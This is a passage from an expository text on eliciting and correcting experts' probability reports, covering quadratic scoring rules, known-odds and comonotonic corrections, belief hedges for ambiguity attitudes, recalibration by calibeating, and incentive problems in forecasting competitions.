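*Appendix D. Experimental Instructions*, by Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, reproduces what the students read. The students got a table of scores from 0 to 10,000 points and an example about snow in Amsterdam in March. If it snowed in 35 years out of 100, someone who stated 35% every year would earn a total of 772,500 points, and someone who stated 30% would earn 770,000. The students learned from this that honest reports earn the most points in the long run, and they could see that a five-percentage-point error lowers the total by about 0.3%. For the actual questions, the experimenters told them that there was no right or wrong answer and that they should choose what they liked best.

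The experimenters paid one group for a single question, drawn at random at the end and worth up to €20. They paid the other group for every question, at up to 17 cents each. Average earnings were almost the same, €15.30 and €15.05.

The correction was smaller in the group paid for every question. This makes sense because good and bad luck largely cancel out over more than a hundred small payments, so the students have less reason to play safe on any one of them. It also fits the small corrections of 2001, when Sonnemans and Offerman paid for every answer. Wakker and colleagues recommend paying for every answer if an investigator cannot correct the reports. They also note that the corrections were larger for individuals than for the group average, as one would expect if some students shaded their reports and others, like subject 25, exaggerated.

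Students reported 50% on 15.3% of the dice questions instead of 5%, and the correction can't undo this excess. If a student reports 50% for known chances of 45%, 50% and 55%, a report of 50% for a share price could mean any of the three.

Nobody knows what the students really believed about the shares, so the experimenters needed an indirect check. They asked about two neighbouring price ranges and then about both ranges together. If beliefs behave like probabilities, the values for the two separate ranges should add up to the value for the combined range.

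Distorted reports fail this test even when the underlying beliefs are additive. Suppose a student with linear utility and Prelec weights believes that each of the two ranges has a 30% chance and the combined range has a 60% chance. Under the quadratic rule, she reports 40%, 40% and 52%, so her reports for the two ranges add up to 80% instead of 52%. Her dice reports would show the same distortion, and using her curve to correct the three reports would recover 30%, 30% and 60%.

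In the experiment, the correction reduced such gaps. Among students paid for one question, for example, the number of gaps of 0.375 to 0.425 fell from 95 to 65. But more than half of the non-additivity remained, which Wakker and colleagues attribute to the effect of unknown odds on beliefs.

The correction moved the reports in the right direction, and students could complete the procedure in one session. This is all Offerman and colleagues claim when they write that the experiment demonstrates the feasibility of their method.

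One weakness of the dice questions is that they contain the answer. A student might copy the 75% from a dice question but distort her report about a share price. Her curve would then be a straight line, and the correction would not remove the distortion. The unlabelled payments of 2001 made copying impossible. In another version of the 2009 instructions, Offerman and colleagues asked students to report a "number" and avoided the term "probability judgment", which gave students less reason to copy. An investigator who finds a perfectly straight curve should consider whether the person was responding to the payments at all.

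### A bonus that removes the flat region

The correction fails in the flat region around 50%, and the half-domain problem still hides the weight of the less likely event. Both problems arise because the better-paid outcome changes at a report of 50%.

Kothiyal and colleagues solve both by adding $100 to the payment if it rains. The forecaster then receives, in hundreds of dollars, 2 − (1 − r)² in rain and 1 − r² in dry weather. A report of 0% pays $100 in either case, a report of 50% pays $175 or $75, and a report of 100% pays $200 or nothing. The bonus doesn't depend on her report, so a forecaster who maximises her expected payment still does best by reporting honestly. But whatever she reports, she never receives less in rain than in dry weather, a property called comonotonicity.

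Rain therefore always has the weight w(p), with no jump at 50%. If utility is linear, the best report is w(p) for every belief p. The table compares the rules for a forecaster with Prelec weights.

| Belief | Ordinary quadratic rule, linear utility | With the bonus, linear utility | With the bonus, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
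| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

In the last two columns, each belief produces a different report, so the investigator can recover every belief from its report. The reports still differ from most of the beliefs. With linear utility, the bonus brings them closer for beliefs of 25% and 45%, but not for the higher beliefs in the table. With square-root utility, the bonus can move them much further away, because it widens the gap between the two payments and makes money in dry weather more valuable to the forecaster. If she believes the chance of rain is 75%, she would report 53%. An investigator who uses a comonotonic rule has to correct the reports and include the same bonus in the dice questions.

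The rule also reveals the weight each forecaster gives to dry weather. Under the ordinary rule, the two forecasters both reported 64% for rain, although their weights for dry weather were 0.36 and 0.20. If the employer asks about dry weather and pays the bonus when it stays dry, they report 36% and 20%, assuming linear utility.

A bonus that is too small only moves the flat region, as Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2018) show in *On proper scoring rules and cumulative prospect theory*. They use the weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains, which makes the ordinary flat region run from 35% to 65%, about twice as wide as with the Prelec function. For the forecaster, a bonus of $50 instead of $100 makes the two payments equal at a report of 25%, so everyone who believes that the chance of rain is between about 7% and 18% would report 25%.

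No bonus is large enough for the logarithmic rule, because its payment for an event that happens falls without limit as the report approaches zero. Whatever the bonus, rain would still pay less than no rain at some low report. Kothiyal and colleagues allow an exception for events that the forecaster is certain to consider more likely than some minimum. The spherical rule, another standard proper rule, has bounded payments, and adding 1 to it gives almost the same curve as the quadratic rule does.

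They also suggest that an investigator can keep the ordinary quadratic rule if he is sure beforehand that the belief lies well above the flat region. This saves the employer the bonus, which averages $75 for an event with a 75% chance.

A bonus can also give the expert a reason to want the event to happen. An employer should not, for example, promise an engineer an extra $100 if a component fails. The employer can instead pay the bonus if the component holds. This reverses the ranking of the outcomes, but the correction works equally well.

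Kothiyal and colleagues support the rule with proofs and calculated curves but did not test it on people. Carvalho and colleagues' arguments are also mathematical. The 2009 experiment used the ordinary quadratic rule, so it did not test whether people respond to the bonus as the theory predicts. Someone might treat the $100 as a separate bet on rain and think about the rest of the payment as before, in which case the flat region could return.

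### Recovering three or more beliefs

When there are more than two outcomes, Carvalho and colleagues make a rule comonotonic by giving each outcome a separate range of payments, so that the outcomes rank in the same order by payment whatever the expert reports. In their example, the lowest-paid outcome pays between 0 and 2, the next between 2.1 and 4.1, and the highest-paid between 4.2 and 6.2. To save money, they suggest giving the lowest range to the outcome the employer considers most likely.

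If utility is linear, the forecaster reports her decision weights, and the investigator can recover her beliefs by starting with the outcome that pays most and working down. For example, a forecaster whose weights follow the Prelec function might report 52% for rain, which pays most, 27% for cloud, and 21% for snow, which pays least.

1. The weight of rain is w(rain). The function reaches 0.52 at a probability of about 60%, so this is her belief in rain.
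2. The weight of cloud is w(rain or cloud) − w(rain). Adding the first two reports therefore gives w(rain or cloud) = 0.79, which corresponds to a probability of 90%. Subtracting the 60% for rain leaves 30% for cloud.
3. Snow gets the remaining 10%.

Applying the inverse of w to each report separately would be wrong. The function equals 0.27 at about 22% and 0.21 at about 14%, so the three results would be 60%, 22% and 14%, which add up to only 96%.

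Curved utility adds a step, because the reports are then no longer equal to the weights. Carvalho and colleagues work through a report of 60%, 30% and 10%, again from the best-paid outcome to the worst. The utility of a payment x is x^0.88, and the weights follow Tversky and Kahneman's function. At the best report, moving a little probability from one outcome to another brings no gain. Let a be the weight of the best-paid outcome and b the combined weight of the best two. The condition then reduces to two equations:

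- 3.4124b − 1.5070a = 2.1897
- 2.9818a − 1.4395b = 0.5475

The solution is a = 0.6271 and b = 0.9186. The weighting function reaches these values at probabilities of 82.2% and 99.1%. The beliefs are therefore 82.2%, 16.9% and 0.9%.

The correction has turned a reported chance of 10% into a belief of less than 1%. We should be somewhat suspicious of such a large change, because it depends heavily on the assumed weighting function. Inverting the Prelec function instead, with the same a and b, gives beliefs of about 73%, 24% and 2%. Both functions are standard descriptions of how people weigh probabilities, but the resulting estimates for the least likely outcome differ by more than a factor of two, and that is often the outcome that matters most to a safety engineer.

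This method also lacks the main advantage of the known-odds correction, because the investigator has to know both utility and weights, which Carvalho and colleagues assume he has measured beforehand. For modest payments, utility is roughly linear, so the investigator can measure w directly by asking dice questions under a two-outcome comonotonic rule. Kothiyal and colleagues call this the most efficient way available to measure w. The investigator can then use the measured curve in the steps above without assuming any formula.

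One can also ask about rain, cloud and snow in three separate yes-or-no questions and correct each answer using the person's curve. This method doesn't require knowing the person's utility or decision weights. The corrected answers may not add up to 100%, which is a problem if someone needs a complete forecast, but checking the total is a useful test of the answers' quality.

### How errors grow in the correction

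People don't give the same answer each time, and the correction can magnify their inconsistency. The correction divides the error in a report by the slope of the curve, so if the curve rises by only half a point for each point of belief, an error of one point in the report becomes an error of two points in the corrected belief. Kothiyal and colleagues therefore warn against shallow stretches of the curve, even where it is not completely flat.

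The next table shows what an error of five points in the report does under the comonotonic quadratic rule, again with Prelec weights.

| Belief | Error in the corrected belief, linear utility (points) | Error in the corrected belief, square-root utility (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| 35% | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| 75% | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Removing the flat region makes it possible to recover middling beliefs from the reports, but the correction makes the errors one and a half to two times as large, so these beliefs are still not easy to measure. At 90% the correction shrinks the error, because the curve is steep there.

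The dice reports also contain errors. Suppose that every answer, about dice or rain, has a standard error of five points, and that the forecaster has linear utility and believes the chance of rain is 50%. If the investigator knew her curve perfectly, the corrected belief would have a standard error of 7.4 points. If only one dice answer determines the curve at that point, the standard error is 10.5 points. With the equivalent of four dice answers it is 8.3, and with ten it is 7.8. More dice questions would hardly help, because the remaining error comes almost entirely from her report about rain.

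Whether correcting a report helps depends on the size of the distortion. At a belief of 75%, Prelec weights lower the report by 11 points, and the correction clearly helps even with few dice questions. But suppose the distortion is only 3.6 points, the average change in the 2001 study, and the curve has a slope of about one. An uncorrected report then has a typical error of 6.2 points, counting both distortion and noise. Correcting it with a single dice answer raises the error to 7.1 points, while correcting it with the equivalent of four dice answers lowers the error to 5.6. An investigator with few dice answers may do better to leave mildly distorted reports uncorrected.

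Twenty dice questions per person, as in 2009, look like a sensible number if the investigator fits a smooth rising curve instead of connecting the points. With known chances five points apart and a slope of 0.7, the true curve rises by only 3.5 points from one question to the next. If each report has a standard error of five points, the second report would be lower than the first about 31% of the time. Even at the ten-point spacing of 2001, this would happen about 16% of the time, so the three students whom Sonnemans and Offerman dropped may have been no more erratic than the others. A smooth curve combines information from neighbouring answers, so twenty questions can give the equivalent of four or more answers at most points.

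The ordinary quadratic rule also reduces the number of questions needed. It treats an event and its complement alike, so a report of 36% for a known chance of 25% carries the same information as a report of 64% for a chance of 75%. Each half of the scale serves as a second measurement of the other. Under a comonotonic rule, the two halves of the curve have different shapes, so the investigator has to measure both and should place extra questions between 30% and 60%, where the curve is shallowest. Twenty questions take up a good part of an expert's session, but a language model could easily answer thousands.

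## Whether a corrected report measures belief, attitude or noise

The known-odds correction adjusts a report about rain using a curve fitted to reports about dice, so it removes only the distortion that the two kinds of report share. If the forecaster dislikes unknown odds, that dislike lowers her report about rain but doesn't change her dice curve, so the correction can't remove it. In Wakker and colleagues' example, the correction raises her report from 52% to 62%. This is her matching probability, but it is still 13 points below her belief.

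### Two corrected reports that do not sum to one

Suppose the employer also uses the rule with a bonus to get a corrected number for dry weather, and it is 32%. The two matching probabilities then sum to 94%. The number for rain is too low, and the number for dry weather is higher than her belief of 25%.

Experiments with gains often find that people strongly avoid unknown odds when an event is likely, avoid them less when it is moderately likely, and prefer them when it is unlikely, according to the summary in *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021). An employer who corrects an expert's estimate of a small risk may therefore still have a number that is too high.

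Theorists disagree about whether such numbers are beliefs. David Schmeidler, whose 1989 model introduced event weights that need not sum to one, interpreted the weight W(E) as an index of belief and assumed that people take known probabilities at face value. Offerman and colleagues dropped that assumption. They first remove the weighting function for known odds, then treat the resulting matching probability as the belief. On their reading, the forecaster believes in rain to degree 0.62 and in dry weather to degree 0.32, and assigns the remaining 0.06 to neither. Kothiyal and colleagues adopt the same reading, mainly to stay close to the tradition of the scoring-rule literature.

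Wakker co-wrote both those papers and *Belief hedges*, which separates belief from attitude differently. In that paper, belief is the ordinary probability the agent would act on if she became neutral towards unknown odds but otherwise stayed the same. Any difference between this probability and her matching probability is attitude.

The contractor covers his site when the chance of rain exceeds 70%, so he would cover it if he used the 75% figure but not if he used the 62%. He has reason to prefer the 75%, because the 62% already includes her attitude to unknown odds. But the gap may also be a sign that her evidence is thin, which he would want to know, so he does better to get her probability and the strength of her evidence separately.

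### Making the beliefs cancel

To separate belief from attitude, the investigator has to measure the attitude without knowing the underlying belief. Baillon and colleagues do this with a belief hedge, a set of events chosen so that the agent's beliefs cancel out, whatever those beliefs are. The smallest belief hedge consists of three events, exactly one of which will happen, and their complements.

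Suppose the forecaster believes the chances are 60% for rain, 30% for cloud and 10% for snow, and an investigator who doesn't know these beliefs measures six matching probabilities.

| Event | Belief (unknown to the investigator) | Matching probability of the event | Matching probability of its complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 60% | 53% | 41% |
| Cloud | 30% | 35% | 59% |
| Snow | 10% | 23% | 71% |
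| Average | 33.3% | 37% | 57% |

The averages in the bottom row are all he needs to measure her attitude.

1. Any three beliefs about rain, cloud and snow sum to 100%, so they average one third. Each complement contains two of the three events, so beliefs in the complements average two thirds. Someone neutral towards unknown odds would therefore have averages of 33.3% and 66.7%, whatever she thinks of the weather.
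2. Those neutral averages sum to 1. The forecaster's sum to 0.94, and the missing 0.06 is her index of ambiguity aversion, b.
3. The neutral averages are 33.3 points apart. Hers are only 20 points apart, so her answers respond to likelihood 60% as strongly as they should. The missing 40% is her index of insensitivity, a = 0.40.
4. Her belief in an event is one half plus the difference between the two matching probabilities in its row, divided by 2(1 − a). For snow this gives 0.5 + (0.23 − 0.71)/1.2, or 10%. For rain it gives 60%, and for cloud 30%.

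The last step assumes that the matching probability is τ + σp for every belief p strictly between 0 and 1, with τ = 0.17 and σ = 1 − a = 0.60. Subtracting the complement's matching probability removes τ, and dividing by σ undoes the compression.

Baillon and colleagues illustrate a larger hedge with an imaginary player in a coordination game, whose opponent will choose one of six levels of effort. The player's matching probabilities are 50% for the lowest level, 30% for the highest and 20% for each of the four in between, which adds up to 160%. With a = 0.43 and b = 0.08, the implied beliefs are 54%, 19% and 7%. So a correction that stops at the matching probability would overstate the player's belief in each middle level by a factor of nearly three. Both parameter values fall within the ranges that Eichberger and Kelsey, who analysed the game, considered plausible based on earlier experiments,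 which were 0.41 to 0.61 for a and −0.15 to 0.12 for b.

Insensitivity can also make people undervalue precautions. If a safety measure cuts the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%, the matching probability of someone with a = 0.43 falls by less than six points, so she undervalues the measure by a factor of almost two.

### Limits of the method

The formula forces the recovered beliefs to sum to one, so their sum can't be used to judge their quality. The beliefs are also quite sensitive to errors in the answers. If each of the six matching probabilities has a standard error of five points, the standard error of a is 0.12 and that of b is 0.04. If a were really 0.28 or 0.52, the same two answers about snow would imply a belief of 17% or 0%. Using more events and repeating questions would help. Baillon and colleagues also advise against including events with beliefs below 5% or above 95%,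 where choices become irregular, but safety engineers often ask about such events.

An investigator also cannot assume that a person has the same attitude to unknown odds on every subject. Baillon and colleagues describe an urn with 90 numbered balls, of which the first 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Dividing the draws into red, odd-numbered non-red and even-numbered non-red gives three events with known chances of one third, and the indexes a and b may both be zero. Dividing the same draws by colour gives different indexes. An investigator may likewise learn little about a forecaster's answers on share prices from her indexes for the weather.

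### Making the attitude cancel

Another method finds a person's belief without measuring her attitude. In *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017) had people compare two bets with equally unfamiliar odds. One paid €50 if the temperature in Rotterdam at 2 p.m. on a future day was below some value z, and the other paid the same if it was above z. The same function, whatever its shape, distorts a person's beliefs about both bets. If she finds the bets equally good, her distorted beliefs are equal, so her undistorted beliefs are also equal and each must be 50%. The z at which she finds the bets equally good is therefore the median of her forecast.

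Two more questions measure the spread. One finds the temperature that splits the range below 0°C into equally likely halves, and the other does the same for the range above 0°C. The interval between those two temperatures contains half of her total probability.

In the experiment, 82 students in Rotterdam answered such questions in December 2012 about the temperature in Rotterdam and New York on 15 January. The average median was 2.6°C for Rotterdam and 0.2°C for New York. When the students answered again, the averages were 3.1°C and 0.0°C. With prizes of €10 instead of €50, they were 2.6°C and −0.2°C. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that the estimated beliefs were well calibrated, and that comparing two events produced much smaller errors than comparing a bet with a sum of money.

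This method needs a quantity that the investigator can divide at any point. Rain is a yes-or-no event, so he can't divide it, but he could look for a threshold temperature such that the forecaster finds a bet on colder weather than that as good as a bet on rain. Her probability for the colder weather would then also be her probability for rain, provided she has the same attitude towards bets on temperature and bets on rain.

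### Hedging between questions

Experimenters usually pay for one randomly drawn question, which lets participants hedge against unknown odds. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A participant bets on red in one question and on black in another, and a fair draw decides which of the two counts. Her overall chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains. Even if she strongly dislikes unknown odds, she has no reason to avoid either bet. She may therefore give both colours a matching probability of 50%, and the investigator would conclude that she is neutral towards unknown odds.

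The six weather questions allow the same hedging, since they include a bet on each event and a bet on its complement. Baillon, Halevy and Li raised this objection to ambiguity experiments in a 2022 paper. If they are right, matching probabilities that sum to one are weak evidence that a person has no attitude to correct for.

Baillon and colleagues reply that such hedging takes considerable sophistication, usually including advance knowledge of later questions, and that people more probably treat each choice in isolation. To hedge, a participant would have to see the whole session as a single gamble, and most evidence on two-stage gambles suggests that people don't. Baillon and colleagues concede that even a few hedgers would contaminate the data, and recommend designs that encourage people to consider each question separately. For instance, an investigator can draw the question that determines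 the payment beforehand and keep it in a sealed envelope, which makes it clear that the other answers don't affect the payment.

### Three explanations for the same answers

A belief hedge shows how far answers depart from probabilities, but not why. The forecaster's 53% for rain and her five other answers have at least three possible explanations.

- She believes the chance of rain is 60% and has a stable attitude to unknown odds that moves her choices.
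- She has no single belief and considers anything from 36% to 76% possible. She gives the lowest chance a weight of 57.5% and the highest a weight of 42.5%, which yields 53%.
- She believes the chance is 60% but isn't sure how to turn that into an answer. She starts from 42.5% and moves only 60% of the way towards her belief, which also yields 53%.

All three models produce exactly the six numbers in the table. In the model with a range, a measures the width of the range, so the gap is partly a feature of her beliefs. In the model with a starting point, or anchor, a is the weight of the anchor and b depends on the anchor's position. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber attribute much of the compression in people's answers to what they call cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about which answer is best for her.

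We can distinguish these explanations only with evidence on how the answers change. In *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018) measured both indexes under time pressure. People in a hurry became less sensitive to differences in likelihood but not more averse to ambiguity. One would expect this if the insensitivity index *a* reflected the effort of answering, since a taste shouldn't depend on how much time people have. The result doesn't rule out a change in belief, because someone in a hurry may consider the evidence less carefully and end up with a vaguer idea of the odds.

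### Lotteries without risk

Even when the odds are known, the weighting function might come from the difficulty of the task. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by taking the risk out of lotteries. His participants saw 100 boxes, some containing money. A lottery paid the contents of one box chosen at random, and its "mirror" paid the average of all 100. If ten boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery is a 10% chance of $25 and the mirror pays $2.50 for certain.

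Someone with linear utility and the Prelec weights values this lottery at about $4.50. A taste for long shots could justify that, but no attitude to risk can justify paying $4.50 for a certain $2.50. Yet Oprea found that people overvalued small shares and undervalued large ones in the mirrors, just as they did in the lotteries. People who made large errors of this kind on mirrors also showed the pattern more strongly in lotteries. He even found something resembling loss aversion in mirrors where nobody could lose. He concluded that much of what economists describe as probability weighting consists of mistakes in valuing something complicated.

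Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, attribute the result to confusing instructions. In their reanalysis, 75% of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong, and those participants chose a plainly worse option 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. The other 25% largely valued mirrors correctly. In a revised version of the comment, they add that this smaller group still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts, and that noisy answers can produce both the pattern and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries.

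Noise can make small shares look overvalued and large ones undervalued, even without systematic distortion, because valuations are bounded at both ends. Suppose people value the mirror worth $2.50 correctly nine times out of ten and otherwise pick an amount between $0 and $25 at random. Their average valuation is $3.50, since there is far more room for error above $2.50 than below it. For a mirror with 90 full boxes, worth $22.50, the average is $21.50. The medians stay at $2.50 and $22.50.

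Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, uses means to defend his finding. He shows that among participants who made no errors in the training questions, the mean valuation of mirrors still departs from the correct value in the predicted direction in every task. The pattern disappears only at the median, which he considers a poor summary of these data because a small change in the distribution would move it. He also argues that the training questions were meant to teach participants the payment rule, and that error rates fell sharply with feedback, so a single early mistake is poor evidence of lasting confusion. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defends the median against the charge that it is unstable and unrepresentative.

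Oprea's further evidence is inconclusive. About 75% of the errors on mirrors go in the direction that prospect theory predicts, even among participants who made no training errors. But if people picked amounts at random over the whole range, 75% to 90% of errors would go that way for shares of 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%. The correlation across people also remains after the exclusions. That is harder to attribute to misunderstood instructions, but the correlation could still arise if some people are careless in both kinds of task.

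A separate comment by Sohn (2025), *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, announces a test of whether people respond as intended to the incentives in Oprea's method of eliciting valuations. Danz and colleagues asked the same question about the binarized rule. If people do not respond as intended to Oprea's method, the valuations of both lotteries and mirrors would be affected.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts Oprea's basic finding but rejects the conclusion many readers drew from it. Kahneman and Tversky derived decision weights from general features of perception and never claimed that the weights were rational or confined to risk, so finding the same pattern without risk supports their account. On this view, complexity explains probability weighting rather than replacing it. Oprea, in a short reply to the Data Colada blog, also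 denies that his paper rejects prospect theory, which he calls a descriptive theory whose object has long been unclear. The empirical dispute about mirrors remains. Wakker calls for more careful experiments and mentions a 2025 working paper by George Wu that did not reproduce the pattern with clear instructions.

### What each explanation means for the correction

The known-odds correction does not depend on whether decision weights are rational. Wakker points out that he, Bleichrodt and Pinto used prospect theory in 2001 to remove irrational distortions from people's choices and recover what they wanted. The correction works the same way and requires only that the forecaster's distortion be the same for dice and for rain.

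Anchoring can violate this requirement. Suppose the forecaster anchors on 50% and gives that anchor a weight of 20% on dice questions, which are easy, and 50% on questions about rain, which are hard. If her belief in rain is 75%, she reports 62.5%. On her dice curve, that report corresponds to a known chance of about 66%, so the correction removes less than a third of the distortion. The error would be larger for harder questions, which tend to be the ones people hire experts to answer.

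Random answers cause the opposite problem. If one in ten of her dice reports is a random number between 0% and 100% and the rest are honest, her average report for a known chance of 90% is 86%. An investigator who fits the curve to averages would raise an honest report of 90% to 94%, and would lower a random report of 10% to about 6%. The correction makes her honest reports less accurate and doesn't fix the random ones. Fitting the curve to medians avoids this, since her median report would still be 90%. An investigator who asks each dice question several times can compare the two curves, and should suspect noise if the averages are closer to 50% than the known chances are but the medians aren't.

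The investigator can also test for anchoring by repeating some of the dice questions with a short time limit. The odds are on the screen in both cases, so the expert's belief should stay the same. If the curve becomes flatter under time pressure, the distortion depends on the conditions under which she answers, and a curve from twenty dice questions answered at leisure will correct too little when she answers a difficult question. A language model's answers may also shift with the wording, so for a model the investigator can vary the phrasing of the dice questions instead of the time limit.

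## Recalibrating experts' probabilities against outcomes

The known-odds correction can fail when the forecaster treats questions about dice differently from questions about rain. If her employer has kept her past forecasts, he can instead compare them with the weather that followed. He doesn't need a model of her utility, her decision weights or her attitude to unknown odds to do this.

Suppose she has reported 70% on 200 days, and it rained on 160 of them, or 80%. The employer then reads her next report of 70% as 80%. He does the same for her other reports, which gives him a map from reported probabilities to observed frequencies. The contractor's threshold for covering his site is 70%, and at 80% covering it saves him 10 on average.

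The map gives an accurate probability, but it doesn't show what she believes. The same record could come from very different forecasters:

- One believes the chance is about 80%, and has linear utility and Prelec weights. Her judgment is right, and the quadratic rule distorts her report.
- Another believes 70% and reports it. She underestimates the chance of rain.
- A third believes 87%, and has square-root utility as well as Prelec weights. She is overconfident, and the payment rule hides it.

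The contractor doesn't need to know which forecaster he is dealing with, but the employer does if he is thinking of changing her payments. Payments that made her report her belief would fix the first forecaster's reports but would not improve the second's. They would change the third's report from 10 points too low to 7 points too high. The employer can tell the cases apart by applying the known-odds correction and then comparing the corrected numbers with the weather.

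### Relabelling without losing discrimination

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, which they last revised in March 2026, describe a forecaster as someone who sorts days into bins. All days with the same report go into one bin, and the report is the bin's label. Her average squared error, which is half of Brier's penalty, then splits exactly into two parts:

squared error = calibration score + refinement score

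The calibration score is the average squared gap between a bin's label and the frequency of rain in it. The refinement score is the variance of the weather within the bins, so it is low when each bin contains days with similar weather. In the example, the 70% bin has a calibration score of (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and a refinement score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Changing the label to 80% reduces the calibration score to 0 without changing the refinement score.

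Relabelling can't help a calibrated forecaster who gives the same probability every day. But suppose it rains every other day, and a forecaster says 75% on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones. She is badly calibrated, but her forecasts separate the wet days from the dry ones perfectly, so relabelling them as 100% and 0% reduces her squared error from 0.0625 to zero. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a procedure with no knowledge of the weather can guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run, so good calibration is weak evidence of expertise.

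An employer can easily correct a forecaster's probabilities in hindsight, but he needs the corrections before he sees the weather. Foster and Hart prove that if he replaces each report with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same report, he lowers the squared error in the long run by at least the forecaster's calibration score. They call this "calibeating" the forecaster. The guarantee holds for any sequence of forecasts and weather, even one that an adversary chooses.

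Recalibrating from past outcomes can take a long time to improve on the original reports. If days with a report of 70% have an 80% chance of rain, the running frequency of rain on those days is more accurate than the report, on average, only once it rests on more than 16 earlier days. It takes about 80 days to make up for its early errors. An employer can speed this up by giving the original report some weight, for example by counting it as ten extra days on which it rained 70% of the time. After ten real days, the typical error is then about 8 percentage points, compared with 13 for the raw frequency and 10 for the uncorrected report.

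People who use a forecast for different decisions care about different errors, and each decision produces its own proper scoring rule. Foster and Hart (2025) show in *Proper Calibeating* that calibration under the quadratic rule carries over to every bounded proper rule, so someone who acts on calibrated forecasts has no systematic regrets, whatever the decision. Calibeating doesn't always carry over, because the running frequency achieves it for rules that change smoothly with the forecast but not for all bounded rules. The contractor's rule jumps at 70%, so the guarantee for smooth rules doesn't cover him. Their more elaborate procedure does, by sorting the days by both the original report and the corrected one.

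### What forecasters compete for

A recalibration map learned from past reports reflects the incentives under which people made them. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) write in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that payments based on proper scoring rules are rare outside experimental labs. Most real forecasting happens in competitions that rank people and reward those at the top. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its best 2% the title of "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference. Recruiters use rankings on the data-science platform Kaggle to find people to hire. A single large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer.

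Reputation can distort reports even when no money is at stake. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a highly ranked forecaster on a question about antitrust lawsuits. He said he would get many points if the answer turned out to be yes, while a no could only be confirmed several years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his score.

A prize for the top score can reward misreporting. Suppose two forecasters think the chance of rain is 80% and 90%, and the one with the better score wins. If both report honestly, the first wins only if it stays dry, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 91%, she wins if it rains, which she thinks has an 80% chance. If she were paid by the quadratic rule instead, reporting 91% would lower her expected payment by about 1.2% of the maximum.

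Risk attitudes don't explain this exaggeration. A contest has only one prize, so utility and decision weights don't affect an expert's best report, just as under the binarized rule, but she now maximises her chance of beating a rival. The same person might therefore shade her reports towards 50% when paid by the quadratic rule and away from it in a contest.

A contest can make it impossible for the best forecaster to win. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) gives an example in which an event has a probability of 50% and Alice is by far the most accurate of three forecasters, but Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't.

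People do exploit this. Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 college basketball contest by modeling both the games and what his competitors would submit, then searching for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Forecasters have less reason to distort their forecasts when a tournament has more questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions about numerical quantities, in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 others under the scoring rule that the platform Metaculus used at the time. Honest forecasts put her in the top three 13.5% of the time, only slightly more than the 10% expected from luck. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These gains are slightly too high because they come from the best of many simulated distortions. With ten or more questions, the gain from distorting one forecast was much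 smaller.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that contestants will not be truthful if one of them is much better than the rest, no matter how many events there are. With two contestants, reports stay close to beliefs if each thinks they could win but isn't sure they will.

Scoring over time can distort reports more than ranking does. In 2021, Good Judgment Open averaged each forecaster's error over the days a question stayed open. Sempere and Lawsen consider a question with a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks and a 90% chance of resolving no after a year. The first two weeks determine the whole score if the answer is yes, but only a twenty-sixth of it if the answer is no, so the best report for those weeks is 74%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a simple remedy. If a question resolves early, the days left until its planned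 closing date still count, with a score of zero.

### Contests that reward honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty the single best policy if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score between 0 and 1, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

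A forecaster's report can't change the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly and a 49.9% chance if she reports 91%.

The lottery's drawback, also visible in these numbers, is that it hardly favours the better forecaster. When there are several events, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent and the forecasters treat them as independent, honest reporting remains their best strategy, and the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of events grows.

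The lotteries' chance of picking the best forecaster grows slowly with the number of events, though. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, one forecaster always says so, and her only rival is always 14 percentage points too high or too low. If both are honest, giving the prize to the higher total score picks the better forecaster 95% of the time after about 120 events, while the lotteries need about 7,000. An organiser with a few dozen questions has to choose between honest reports and a good chance of finding the best forecaster.

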